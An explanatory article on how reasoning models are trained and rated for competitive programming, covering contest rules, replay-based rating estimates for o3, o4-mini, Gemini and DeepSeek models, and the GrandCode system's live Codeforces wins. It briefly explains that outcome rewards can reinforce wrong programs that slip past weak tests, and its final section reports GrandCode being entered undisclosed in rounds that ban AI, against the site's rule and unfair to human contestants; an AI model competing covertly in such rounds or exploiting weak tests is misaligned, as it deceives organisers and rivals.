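# Reasoning models in live programming contests and on new olympiad problems

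## How programming contests work and how models are trained for them

Competitive programming is a sport in which people write short programs to solve algorithmic puzzles within a time limit. A server runs each program on data the contestant cannot see and soon reports whether the program is correct. The first contests were held in the 1970s, and hundreds of thousands of people now take part. The best-known events are the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for secondary-school pupils, and the weekly rounds on the website Codeforces.

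AI researchers adopted the contests as a test of reasoning because grading is automatic, the problems are new each time, and thousands of people attempt the same problems on the same day, so AI results can always be compared with human ones. In 2022 the best AI system performed roughly as well as an average contestant. The strongest models now have higher ratings than nearly all human programmers, and in 2026 they won live events. People still disagree about whether these results reflect an ability to solve hard problems unlike any seen before or a very wide command of known methods that fit most contest problems.

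### From statement to verdict

One example of a contest problem is "Backspace", from Codeforces, which Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) print in full in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. The input is two strings of lowercase letters, s and t. The task is to decide whether someone typing s in order can end up with exactly t by pressing Backspace in place of any of the letters. Each Backspace deletes the last letter still on the screen, or does nothing if the screen is empty. If s is "ababa" and t is "ba", the answer is yes, because pressing Backspace instead of the first and fourth letters leaves "ba".

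The constraints come after the story. Each string may have up to 100,000 letters, and one input may contain many pairs of strings with 200,000 letters in all. The program gets two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory. The problem statement ends with a sample of four pairs of strings and their correct answers.

The obvious program tries every combination of letters and Backspaces and checks whether any of them leaves t on the screen. It is correct, and it finishes at once on the sample, where the longest s has six letters and therefore 64 combinations. With 40 letters there are about a trillion combinations. With 100,000 letters the number of combinations has some 30,000 digits, which is too many for any computer to try.

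A trained contestant might instead use dynamic programming, a method that every serious contestant learns. The program fills in a table that records, for every opening stretch of s and every opening stretch of t, whether the one can produce the other, and it works out each entry from earlier ones. This approach is also correct, but two strings of 100,000 letters give a table of ten billion entries, and filling them in one by one will take several times longer than the two seconds allowed.

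The solution that passes starts from the end of both strings. If the last letters match, the program moves back one letter in each. If they differ, the last letter of s must be replaced with a Backspace, which also deletes the letter before it, so the program moves back two letters in s. If t runs out first, the answer is yes, because pressing Backspace in place of every letter left at the front of s leaves none of them. If s runs out first, the answer is no. This takes at most 100,000 steps. All three programs are logically correct, but two exceed the time limit. Experienced contestants therefore use the constraints as a clue, since a limit of 100,000 letters means that comparing every position with every other is probably too slow.

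The contestant sends the program to the server, called the judge, which runs it on the hidden tests, a large set of inputs that includes awkward cases and inputs of the maximum size. The contestant learns whether the program passed but, as Li and colleagues note, not necessarily why it failed. At the ICPC, a rejected program gets one of four labels: compilation error, run-time error, time limit exceeded or wrong answer.

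Keeping the tests secret matters because a program can pass the sample without solving the problem. For Backspace, a program that prints "YES NO NO YES" whatever the input would pass the sample. Sample cases therefore earn zero points at the IOI. Hidden tests can also be too weak. Li and colleagues estimated that, in collections of contest problems used in earlier research, 30 to 60 percent of the programs that passed were wrong because there were too few tests. In their own collection, which had additional generated tests, the figure was 4 percent.

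### How the contests differ

Codeforces has run since 2009. Its standard rounds last about two hours and are open to anyone with an account. Contestants rated 1900 or higher may enter Division 1, which has the harder problems, and those rated below 2100 may enter Division 2. Division 3 is for people rated below 1600, and Division 4 is for those below 1400. In the standard format, each problem has a point value that falls every minute, and a contestant loses further points for each rejected attempt. Two people who solve the same problems can therefore finish hundreds of places apart. A model that answers within minutes has an advantage under this rule, even if it solves no problem that its human rivals could not.

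The IOI gives partial credit. Contestants work alone for five hours on each of two days. Each day has three tasks worth 100 points each, for a total of 600. A task is divided into subtasks, parts with easier limits that the judge scores separately. If Backspace were an IOI task, its setters might offer 20 points for strings of up to 15 letters and another 30 for strings of up to 2,000, and both of the slow programs would earn points. A program's score on a subtask is its score on the worst test case, so failing one test usually loses all the subtask's points. Contestants can submit more than one program, and their best result on each subtask counts. In an example from the IOI's 2026 rules, a contestant whose first program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks, and whose second earns 0 and 40, ends with 70.

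Each IOI contestant may make up to 50 submissions per task and sees the subtask scores after every one. Few people have time to write 50 different programs for a task, but a system that can write thousands in an afternoon can use all 50 submissions to collect points one subtask at a time. Roughly the top twelfth of contestants receive gold medals, the next sixth silver and the next quarter bronze, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026).

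The ICPC gives no partial credit. Three students from one university share a single computer for five hours and face ten or more problems. The judges rank teams by the number of problems solved and break ties by lowest total time. Each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted program, plus 20 minutes for every earlier rejection, except for compilation errors. A problem solved at minute 90 after two wrong answers therefore adds 130 minutes. Unsolved problems add no time. The top four teams in the World Finals win gold. Sharing a computer is a handicap for humans, who have to wait their turn to type solutions they have already worked out, but it matters little for a model that can work on all the problems at once.

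AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, holds finals in two divisions. It invited twelve people to each of its 2026 finals based on their 2025 results. The algorithm division resembles the contests above. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* had five problems worth between 900 and 2,500 points, with ties broken by time plus five minutes for each incorrect attempt. The open version, listed at 420 minutes on AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* page, gives an idea of how hard the problems are.

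In the heuristic division, contestants all work on one problem, such as a routing or packing task, and compete to find the best answer. AtCoder chooses problems for which it expects the best possible answer to be hard to find. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* ran over two days, and contestants could resubmit every five minutes without penalty and see a provisional ranking. After the contest, AtCoder ran each person's last valid submission on fresh inputs, so tuning a program to the provisional inputs did not help. Doing well in this division takes long rounds of trial and measurement, so a win is little evidence that a model can find the one decisive idea in an algorithm problem.

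### What a rating means

A Codeforces rating summarises how someone has placed against other people. Contestants gain points when they finish a round higher than their rating predicted and lose points when they finish lower. The method is related to the Elo system used in chess. Two contestants with equal ratings are equally likely to finish ahead of each other, and the wider the gap, the more likely the higher-rated contestant is to finish ahead. Contestants earn the title of Expert at 1600, Grandmaster at 2400 and Legendary Grandmaster at 3000. Very few people have passed 4000.

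Problems are rated on the same scale as contestants. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines a problem's rating as the contestant rating that gives a 50 percent chance of solving it. The problem Backspace is rated 1500. More than 99.9 percent of participants fail to solve problems rated above 3000.

A contestant's percentile depends on the group it is measured against. Li and colleagues tested their system AlphaCode on ten past Codeforces contests, and on average it finished in the top 54.3 percent, slightly below the middle. Yet the rating they estimated from those results, 1238, put it in the top 28 percent of users who had competed in the previous six months. They attribute the difference to strong contestants competing more often than weak ones, which makes the field in any one contest stronger than the membership as a whole.

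The other property, which matters more for AI, is that contestants with different strengths can have the same high rating, because a rating depends on where they finish. One contestant may solve every problem of middling difficulty very quickly but never attempt the hardest, while another may be slower but occasionally solve a problem that almost nobody else can.

### From mass sampling to reasoning models

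AlphaCode, which DeepMind presented in 2022, generated up to a million candidate programs for each contest problem. Li and colleagues trained its language model on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on contest problems with their solutions. The system discarded candidates that failed the sample tests, grouped the rest by how they behaved, and submitted at most ten. It solved 34.2 percent of the problems held back from training. AlphaCode 2 (2023), which also generated up to a million candidates per problem, solved nearly twice as many problems and reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces, according to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

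A model that writes a correct program once in ten thousand attempts will eventually solve the problem, provided that something can pick out the correct program. Researchers use pass@k to measure the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. This is the highest score that any method of selecting among those attempts could achieve. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while solving problems, rather than during training.

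OpenAI's o1 (2024) uses test-time compute differently. Before answering, it writes a long chain of thought in which it can try an approach, notice an error and start again. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to do this is called a reasoning model. When an answer is hard to check, o1's successor, o3, often uses a technique familiar to human contestants. It first writes a slow, simple program, then compares that program's output on small inputs with the output of the fast program it plans to submit. For Backspace, the slow program could be the one that tries every combination. The OpenAI researchers had built similar checks by hand for an earlier system, and report that o3 developed the technique through training.

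Reinforcement learning for programming uses a simple signal called the outcome reward. In each batch of training by Ficek and colleagues, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 64 problems, and every attempt was a chain of thought that ended in a C++ program. The training system compiled and ran the programs and gave a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. It then adjusted the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely and attempts like the failures less likely. If all 16 attempts at a problem succeeded, or all 16 failed, the model learned nothing from that problem because the rewards were all the same.

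This procedure doesn't check the reasoning. An attempt could run to 255,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the length of a couple of novels, and receive a single number at the end. A lucky guess earns the same 1 as a careful proof if both lead to a program that passes, while a good idea with a slip in the last line earns 0. The model can't earn the reward through persuasive writing, and no human has to grade its attempts. But if the tests miss an error, the wrong program counts as a success, and the model becomes more likely to write others like it.

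Reinforcement learning is also only the last stage of training. Ficek and colleagues first trained the same model on 1.2 million worked solutions written by a stronger model. The 22,000 problems came from online platforms and from 16 families of contests over two decades.

### Recalled problems, recalled techniques and new ideas

A reasoning model could arrive at the fast solution to Backspace in three ways, and the judge would accept it in each case, even if the submitted code were identical. The model may have remembered the problem. Solutions appear online soon after a Codeforces round, and if this one was in the training data, or if the model could look it up, the result is contaminated. Or the model may never have met Backspace but have adapted a technique from many problems in which working from the end of a string removes the need to choose. Such a technique is a template, which is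 a known algorithm, data structure or solution pattern that a solver can reuse with small changes. Or the model may have had no pattern to follow and have worked out from the statement alone that letters disappear in pairs, so that a mismatch at the end leaves only one option.

Of these, recall of the problem is the easiest to rule out, because researchers can test a model on problems before they or their solutions are public. Ficek and colleagues did such a prospective run with the problems of IOI 2026. Where that is impossible, researchers can look for signs of copying, as Li and colleagues did for AlphaCode. They concluded that it did not solve problems by duplicating sections of code from its training data. This does not show whether AlphaCode had learned the methods behind that code, and a prospective run does not show this for newer models either.

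Telling a recalled technique from a new idea is much harder and partly a matter of judgement. Every solution is built from known parts, but a sufficiently unusual combination of them counts as a new idea. Backspace is a borderline case, since the remark about pairs is specific to this problem but working backwards is an old trick. The extremes are still clear enough to be useful. Zheng and colleagues distinguish problems that are much easier with a ready-made template from observation-heavy problems, which require a single insight and then only a little code. A model that depends on templates should do worse on observation-heavy problems than its rating would suggest.

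Relying on templates is an accepted part of contest skill. Human contestants do it all the time, and the organisers know it. Li and colleagues point out that setters write new problems knowing that contestants may draw on old ones, from memory or by searching. Each ICPC team may have three copies of a reference document at its desk, which teams usually fill with prepared code. The IOI bans books and notes, so its contestants memorise templates by solving hundreds or thousands of old problems, until they can recognise a standard method at a glance.

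A very high Codeforces rating may be weaker evidence of inventiveness in a model than in a human. People have limited memory and a few years of practice, so they can hardly reach the top of Codeforces without often solving problems unlike any they have practiced. A very high human rating is therefore good evidence of inventiveness. A model trained on a large part of the world's published contest problems could in principle earn the same rating mostly with techniques it already knows, and then do much worse than a human with that rating on a hard problem that those techniques don't solve.

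## Ratings estimated from simulated contests

People earn a Codeforces rating by competing in live rounds, but Codeforces restricts the use of AI in those rounds, so AI models mostly can't earn one this way. For this reason, *CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models only on rounds that had already ended. Most published ratings of models come from replays of this kind. Researchers give the model the problems from a past round, judge its programs, and estimate the rating of a human contestant with the same results. They have to decide which rounds to use, how many attempts to allow and how to count the model's speed, and these decisions can change a rating by hundreds of points.

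### OpenAI's replay of twelve rounds

OpenAI described its procedure in detail in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, published in February 2025. Its researchers used 12 rounds open to Division 1 contestants, held between December 2023 and August 2024, after the training data for o3 ended. They also searched for signs that the model had seen the problems in training and found none. They left out one round because it included an interactive problem, in which the contestant's program exchanges messages with the judge, and this was awkward to grade.

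For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 programs. A learned scoring function ranked them, and o3 could make ten submissions. The researchers ran these on the complete set of tests and counted the problem as solved if any of the ten passed. Human contestants are at a disadvantage because during a round they see only the results of a smaller set of tests, the pre-tests, and may not learn that a program is wrong until it is too late to send another. The researchers consider the difference small because pre-tests in Division 1 are usually strong. Their results support this, since o3 needed only one submission for 62 of the 73 problems it solved.

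Speed was a bigger difficulty, because the scoring rewards it and a model with enough hardware can work on all the problems at once. To avoid giving o3 this advantage, the researchers gave it, for each problem it solved, the median score of the humans who had solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts. If o3 passed on its second submission, for example, it received the median score of the humans who had also failed once before solving the problem. The researchers calculate that o3 would have received a higher rating if they had used its real thinking time on a very large cluster.

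The scores for a round add up to a total, and the total gives o3 a place among the human contestants. To turn places into a rating, the researchers used the Elo formula for the probability that contestant A finishes ahead of contestant B, where R stands for each one's rating:

P(A ahead of B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 400-point lead, for example, gives A a 10 in 11 chance of finishing ahead. The humans' ratings are public, so the only unknown is o3's. The researchers chose the rating that made o3's actual finishes most probable, averaging so that rounds with more contestants did not count for more. When they tested the method on humans, it recovered their known ratings.

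GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had an estimated rating of 808, higher than 11 percent of human competitors. An early version of o1 reached 1258, and the finished o1 reached 1673, higher than 89 percent. OpenAI then trained o1 further on programming problems, and the resulting system, o1-ioi, reached 1807. Discarding programs that failed the sample tests raised its rating to 2092, and a full selection procedure, which grouped and ranked the programs, raised it to 2214. The extra training therefore added 134 points, while better selection among the programs added another 407 without changing the model.

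The o3 model reached an estimated rating of 2724, above 99.8 percent of competitors and among the top 200 active ones. It did not use the selection procedure that people had designed for o1-ioi, but the learned ranking still helped. Judging by how many of the 1,162 programs were correct, ten picked at random would have solved about 62 of the 102 problems on average, while o3 solved 73 with the ranking. The best humans solved more than 85 percent of the problems in the rounds they entered, compared with 72 percent for o3.

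### Which problems o3 solved

OpenAI's researchers published the result for every problem used to estimate the 2724 rating. The results are grouped by difficulty below.

| Problem rating | Problems | Solved by o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2500 | 60 | 57 |
| 2500 to 2900 | 18 | 13 |
| 3000 to 3400 | 14 | 3 |
| 3500 | 10 | 0 |

o3 generally did worse as the problems got harder, as a human would. But it solved three very hard problems, rated 3100, 3300 and 3400, and missed three rated 2000 or lower. Two of those lower ratings look wrong, because the problems came last in their rounds, where setters usually put the hardest. The third, 1943B, was the second problem in its round and is rated 2000. Only one of o3's 1,162 programs for it was correct, and the ranking did not select it.

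By the Elo formula, a contestant rated 2724 should fail a problem like 1943B about once in 66 tries and solve one rated 3400 about once in 50. A few such unlikely results among 102 problems could be luck. Luck is a weaker explanation for the share of o3's programs that were correct on each problem, because each share comes from more than a thousand attempts. About 12 percent were correct on the problem rated 3300, and about the same on the one rated 3400. Only 10 percent were correct on 1943A, which is rated 1300 and would be routine for most serious contestants, and less than 1 percent were correct on another problem, rated 1700.

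So the problems that are hard for o3 differ from those that are hard for human contestants. A single rating hides this difference because its calculation assumes that a contestant's chance of solving a problem falls steadily as the problem's rating rises. The pattern would fit a model that has learned templates for some very hard problems but not for some easy ones. But the researchers did not sort the problems by type, so it could also have other causes, such as a tendency to mishandle special cases.

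### Two other ways to compute a rating

OpenAI graded the programs on its own machines. Quan and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, instead wrote a bot that submitted each program to Codeforces. Their benchmark, CodeElo, therefore uses the real hidden tests and times programs on the same computers as human contestants' programs. It can also grade the roughly 30 percent of problems that have more than one right answer, each of which needs a special checking program that outsiders usually can't obtain.

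The researchers tested models on 54 rounds from May to November 2024. They left out the rounds reserved for Division 1, because most models at the time struggled with even the easiest problems there. Each model had eight attempts per problem. Failed attempts lowered a model's score, but time did not, since the researchers assumed a model would submit everything within the first minute.

For each round they found the rating r that fits the model's place m among n human contestants with ratings r₁ to rₙ:

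m = sum over all i of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

Each term is the probability that a particular human finishes ahead of the model, so the sum is the expected number of humans ahead of it. The sum falls as r rises, so a simple search finds the r at which it equals m. The model's final rating is the average of its ratings across rounds. The best model tested, OpenAI's o1-mini, was rated 1578.

Their results also show that a model's estimated rating depends heavily on the choice of rounds. o1-mini's was 1906 in Division 3 rounds and 1197 in the harder rounds that combine Divisions 1 and 2. For most models, single-round ratings had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points, and averaging over 54 rounds reduced the uncertainty to about 50. With only 12 rounds, as in OpenAI's test, the same spread would leave an uncertainty of roughly 90 to 140 points. OpenAI's figure may be less uncertain than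 that, because Quan and colleagues mostly tested weak models, whose rank in a round could change greatly if they solved one more problem.

LiveCodeBench Pro, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, doesn't use places at all. It compares the model with the problems. If a problem has rating d and the model has rating r, the probability that the model solves it is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

The researchers record which problems the model solves and look for the rating r that best explains the results. They start with a prior, a bell-shaped curve of plausible ratings, which keeps the estimate from becoming extreme when there are few results. Solving a problem faster does not raise the estimate. Zheng and colleagues estimate that assuming instant typing, as some technical reports do, adds 200 to 300 points to a model's rating. CodeElo's first-minute rule is one such assumption.

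The formula also shows how a gap in ratings affects the chance of solving a problem. For a problem rated 3000 and a model rated 2116, the exponent is 884/400, or 2.21. Ten to that power is about 162, so the probability of a solution is about 1 in 163, or 0.6 percent. For a model rated 2719, the exponent is about 0.70 and the probability is about 17 percent.

### Why o4-mini has such different ratings

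OpenAI reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini, a small reasoning model it released in 2025. In that test, the model had several attempts and could use tools, including a terminal for running code. Zheng and colleagues measured a rating of 2116 for o4-mini-high, the model's longest-reasoning setting, with one attempt per problem and no tools.

The medium setting's rating rose from 1793 with one attempt per problem to 2334 with up to ten. Testing of o4-mini-high stopped at three attempts per problem because each pass through the problems cost about $200.

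Much of a rise like this comes simply from allowing more attempts. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a certain kind of problem in one attempt. The Elo formula then places the model 382 points below the problems. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent, which places the model 108 points above them. Its rating has risen by 490 points, although it is no better at reasoning. In practice attempts are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem once will probably do so again.

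The one-attempt rating of 2116 probably understates how o4-mini-high would place in a real round. Human contestants compile and test their programs before submitting them, and they may resubmit after a failure for a points penalty. The problems' ratings come from people working under those conditions, so a model that has one attempt and cannot run its code is at a disadvantage. A rating based on ten attempts with no penalty for failures overstates the model's performance.

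Even with ten attempts, the medium setting stayed 385 points below OpenAI's figure. Zheng and colleagues guess that tools explain most of the remaining gap, and they give plausible reasons. With a terminal, the model can fix compilation errors, run the sample tests, and compare its program with a slow but reliable one, as o3 does. It can also solve many small cases by brute force and look for a pattern, which helps most when the key observation is hard to find by reasoning alone. They also noticed that o4-mini-high made unusually many compilation errors without tools, as if it had learned in training to rely on a compiler to catch them.

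The two figures may differ in more than tools, which weakens the argument. The 2334 is for the medium setting, and the high setting was rated 323 points higher with one attempt. If ten attempts had helped the high setting as much as the medium one, it would have reached 2657. If OpenAI's 2719 is for the high setting, tools would then account for only about 60 points. The high setting may have gained less from ten attempts, since a stronger setting has fewer easy failures to correct. OpenAI and Zheng and colleagues may also have used different problems and formulas. A proper test would run one model at one setting on the same problems, with and without tools, but Zheng and colleagues computed ratings only without them. Tools very likely helped o4-mini, but these figures are compatible with a gain of a few dozen points or several hundred.

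### Ratings reported in 2026

In February 2026, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced a Codeforces rating of 3455 for the company's specialised reasoning mode, 731 points above o3's rating a year earlier and well into the Legendary Grandmaster range. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), the test used 222 problems from rounds held between April and October 2025, and the model had a single attempt at each. The Codeforces user dhuamanilu (2026) noted that Google listed the result as achieved with no tools.

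These conditions are stricter than the ones under which o3 reached 2724 with ten submissions chosen from 1,162 programs. Tools may have helped o4-mini, but a later model evidently did not need them. Google's test was lenient in one respect, because it included only problems rated above 1500 by clist.by, a separate website that tracks contests. Leaving out easier problems would help a model that sometimes fails them, and o3 often wrote wrong programs for a problem rated 1300. By the Elo formula, someone rated 3455 should fail a problem rated 1500 about once in 77,000 attempts, so a single failure would lower the estimate sharply. Google DeepMind computed the rating itself and does not give the formula.

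DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, followed OpenAI's procedure more closely. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from June, describes a test on 114 problems from 14 Division 1 rounds held between May and November 2025. The model wrote 32 programs for each problem, and DeepSeek drew ten at random, in random order, to serve as its submissions. As in OpenAI's test, a solved problem earned the median score of the humans who had solved it after the same number of failed submissions. DeepSeek then calculated the expected rating over all possible draws. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of two models, received a rating of 3206, which would have placed it 23rd on the human leaderboard. With a shorter reasoning setting, its rating was 2919.

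Drawing submissions at random, without ranking them, makes this rating more conservative than o3's. But DeepSeek's own experts wrote the tests, and if those tests are weaker than the ones on Codeforces, some wrong programs will have passed and the rating is too high.

The same report gives 3168 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 3052 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Six months earlier, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) listed 2708 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2537 for GPT-5. It also listed 2701 for Speciale, a DeepSeek model that used 77,000 tokens per problem, compared with 22,000 for Gemini 3 Pro.

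By September 2026 a smaller DeepSeek model had the highest rating. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 3471 on what it calls an internal benchmark. It gives Codeforces ratings only for DeepSeek's own models, so it offers no comparison with Google's 3455. It also gives new ratings for two earlier models: 3348 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, up 142 points from DeepSeek's June report, and 3289 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, up 237. DeepSeek may have updated the models or changed the set of rounds. Either way, both increases are far larger than the 16-point gap between 3471 and Google's 3455.

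All the rounds in the Google and DeepSeek-V4 tests had ended months before the companies published their results, and solutions to the problems were online. None of these tests was prospective, so they rule out contamination only if the models' training data stopped before the rounds took place, as OpenAI says was the case for o3.

### Measuring a rating near the top

Replays are good enough to show that the leading models of 2026 outperform almost all human contestants on recent rounds. Ratings such as 3206 and 3455 exceed the ordinary Grandmaster level of 2400 by more than the uncertainties described here can explain. Replays are much less reliable for ranking the leading models or comparing them with the best few humans.

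Estimated ratings are imprecise partly because there are too few hard problems. A contestant rated 3455 should solve a problem rated 2500 more than 99 times in 100, so solving it does almost nothing to distinguish a true rating of 3300 from one of 3600. Only problems near the contestant's level help with that. In OpenAI's set, 24 of the 102 problems were rated 3000 or higher. If someone with a true rating of 3455 attempted the whole set, those 24 would supply more than nine-tenths of the information about their rating, and the estimate would still have a standard error of about 80 points. Two contestants whose true ratings differed by 50 points would quite often be ranked in the wrong order. This calculation assumes that the Elo formula describes the contestant well. It did not describe o3 well, because o3 had an odd mixture of successes and failures.

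The ratings of the hardest problems are also uncertain, because they are calculated from human results and hardly anyone solves these problems. Ten problems in OpenAI's set share its highest rating, 3500, although they probably differ considerably in difficulty.

Strong models also have too few human opponents near their level. A Codeforces rating is relative, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that it does not change if all contestants improve by the same amount. For a model that would rank 23rd in the world, only a few dozen contestants matter, and not all of them enter every round.

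The methods stop working properly if a model beats everyone. In a round with 1,001 human contestants, all rated 2200, the CodeElo equation would give whoever takes first place a rating of 3400 for the round, whether they won by a single minute or solved twice as many problems as anyone else. OpenAI's method would have no best estimate for a model that won every round, because a higher rating would always fit the results better. The same would be true in LiveCodeBench Pro for a model that solved every problem, except that the prior would hold the estimate down, so the rating would depend heavily on which prior the researchers had chosen.

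The rule about median human scores also becomes less reliable, because it requires at least one person who solved the problem after the same number of failures as the model. If only two people solved a problem, both on the first attempt, and the model needed three attempts, there is no such person. If nobody solved it, there is no human score to use. Yet problems that few or no people solved would best distinguish a model that has mastered the standard methods from one that can go beyond them.

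## Live entries on Codeforces, at the ICPC and at AtCoder

A live contest entry is always a prospective run, and the organisers rather than the researchers choose the problems, time limit and scoring. A live result is therefore better evidence than a replay, if someone other than the developer can confirm how the system took part. AI companies competed at the ICPC and AtCoder with the organisers' consent, but the best-known entry on Codeforces, which restricts AI, was undisclosed.

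### Codeforces and its AI rule

In September 2024 OpenAI released two early versions of o1, o1-preview and o1-mini, and Codeforces users began testing them immediately. In a discussion opened by the user sberens, one contestant gave o1-mini five past problems rated 1600, and it solved three. Those problems were already online, so the model may have seen them in training. But The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in a live contest o1 had come close to the title of Master, which starts at a rating of 2100.

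Another contestant in the discussion doubted that systems of this type could reach Grandmaster, because hard problems take several steps of reasoning and the chance of getting every step right shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. For example, a model with an 80 percent chance of getting each step right would have only an 11 percent chance of completing ten steps without an error. This argument assumes that the model can't detect and correct a wrong step. Five months later OpenAI published an estimated rating for o3 that was well above Grandmaster level.

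Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, responded to o1 with a rule for all rated rounds that covers both official contestants and people who take part out of competition. They may use AI to translate a problem statement directly and to complete routine code. They may not give an AI system any part of a problem to get a solution, or ask it to repair a program that the judge has rejected. The rule makes no exception for research, but it allows any use of AI outside contests.

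When a user objected that AI use would be almost impossible to detect, Mirzayanov conceded that an online contest can't enforce every rule strictly. Codeforces also can't tell whether a contestant has a large team supplying the ideas. It does remove some people, though. After the Good Bye 2025 round, it removed 124 people ranked above a user called ink65536, who rose from 3141st place to 3017th. The user attributed all 124 removals to AI use, although some may have been for other kinds of cheating. Mirzayanov's rule was still on the site in April 2026.

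### How GrandCode works

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *GrandCode* that their system finished first in three Codeforces rounds in March 2026. Their team, DeepReinforce, built it from several models. The largest is the main solver, which does most of the reasoning and writes the programs. It is a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-397B.

Before GrandCode's solver starts, a smaller model proposes a hypothesis about the problem. For a Codeforces problem called "Binary Not Search and Queries", one possible hypothesis is that a certain maximum equals the greatest distance between the first and last appearance of any value in a list. GrandCode generates many small inputs, finds the true answer to each by trying every possibility, and checks whether the hypothesis gives the same answer. If it doesn't, the smaller model receives the counterexample and revises the hypothesis.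 A hypothesis that passes all the checks goes into the solver's prompt.

This procedure is one answer to the argument about accumulating errors, because GrandCode tests a step before building on it. It also suits observation-heavy problems. For Backspace, the model could guess that a mismatch at the end always removes two letters of s, and check this on thousands of short strings without proving it. Human contestants often work this way too.

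On 200 test problems, the model's first hypothesis passed the checks 52 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent before training. Allowing five hypotheses raised the figure only to 57 percent, so when the first guess failed, the next four usually failed as well. Because a correct hypothesis can still be useless, a later stage of training gave the model extra reward if the solver wrote better programs with the hypothesis than without it.

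GrandCode can also compute the answers for a few small cases and look up the resulting sequence in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public catalogue. If the sequence is listed, its entry may include a formula. In that case the system has retrieved a known result instead of discovering one, even though the contest problem is new.

GrandCode has no access to the hidden tests, so another model writes difficult inputs for the candidate programs. GrandCode keeps an input if two candidates give different answers, since this usually means at least one of them is wrong. The solver submits only programs that pass these tests. In a trial on 50 problems, this raised the number accepted by Codeforces from 42 to 48. A separate model condenses the solver's chain of thought, which can exceed 100,000 tokens on hard problems.

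Training on an attempt with so many stages is slow. Compiling and running a program can take more than a minute, and the solver has already changed by the time the final reward arrives. Li, Sun and colleagues therefore adjust the model twice, first with an intermediate reward as soon as a stage ends, and later with a correction equal to the final reward minus the intermediate one. If a stage first earned 0.3 and the complete attempt later earned 1, the correction would be 0.7.

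GrandCode's most unusual feature is that it keeps training during the contest. For easy problems, the solver writes many programs in parallel. If that fails, the system trains the solver on that one problem by adjusting a small set of added parameters and leaving the original model unchanged.

This training needs a reward that doesn't depend on the hidden tests. A program gets no reward if it fails to run or if its answers on small inputs differ from a slow brute-force program's. Otherwise, its reward depends on how many times faster it runs than the brute-force program. For Backspace, the dynamic-programming solution would get a higher reward than the program that tries every combination, and the solution that starts from the end would get the highest of the three. The solver can learn from its attempts even when all of them are too slow for the judge, which the usual outcome reward doesn't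 allow.

In a contest, a single good program is enough, so GrandCode also gives the best attempts more weight. It ranks the attempts by reward and gives the attempt ranked j a weight proportional to e^(−λj). If λ is 0, all attempts count equally. With four attempts and a λ of 1, the best gets 64 percent of the weight and the worst gets 3 percent. GrandCode raises λ during training. It also shows the solver its earlier programs for the problem, their scores, and a summary of the strategies it has tried.

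Li, Sun and colleagues measured the effect of these stages on 100 problems, with 20 at each of five levels of difficulty. Before reinforcement learning, GrandCode solved 72 problems, including 7 of the 20 hardest. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 81 and 13, and training on individual problems raised them to 85 and 15. Most of the gain on the hardest problems therefore came from reinforcement learning before the contest. Training on individual problems added only two of them, too few to estimate its value precisely. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 75 of the 100 problems, including 7 of the hardest.

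### GrandCode's three first places

The three rounds took place within nine days. The results that Li, Sun and colleagues report are as follows.

| Round | Division | Time allowed | Time to finish all tasks | Separate score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1087 | 2 | 2 h | 51 min | 9,269 | 8,334 |
| 1088 | 1 and 2 combined | 2 h 30 min | 1 h 41 min | 16,511 | 15,008 |
| 1089 | 2 | 2 h 15 min | 57 min | 11,596 | 9,506 |

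The separate score adds up what each solution earned when GrandCode submitted it independently, as soon as it was ready. It leaves out some penalties for repeated attempts. The joint score is what a single account earned by submitting all the solutions, some of them later. Only the joint score is comparable with a human contestant's. It is 9 to 18 percent lower than the separate score, but screenshots of the standings show that it still earned first place each time.

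Two of the three wins were in Division 2. Contestants rated too high for that division can take part out of competition, and Li, Sun and colleagues count legendary grandmasters among those GrandCode beat. But Division 2 problems are a poor test of legendary grandmasters, who can expect to solve nearly all of them. The order at the top therefore depends largely on speed, which favours an AI system.

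Round 1088 is much stronger evidence because it was open to both divisions and included harder problems. GrandCode solved all nine tasks with 49 minutes left. But this was only one round, and results vary widely between rounds.

GrandCode's results on its own benchmark are also a reason for caution. The system solved all 22 tasks in the live rounds but failed on a quarter of the benchmark's hardest problems. If four of the live tasks were as hard as those problems, it would have had about a 32 percent chance of solving all four. GrandCode could also learn from the judge's verdicts during the rounds, and it needed as many as four submissions for a task.

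GrandCode's developers entered it through ordinary user accounts without disclosing that it was an AI system. This broke the Codeforces rule and was unfair to the people it competed against. It also weakens the evidence, because no organiser could check whether people had helped, how much hardware the system used, or whether the team had entered other rounds with worse results. Screenshots can confirm only places and scores. Codeforces does not appear to have responded publicly to the paper, or to have allowed an AI system to enter a rated round.

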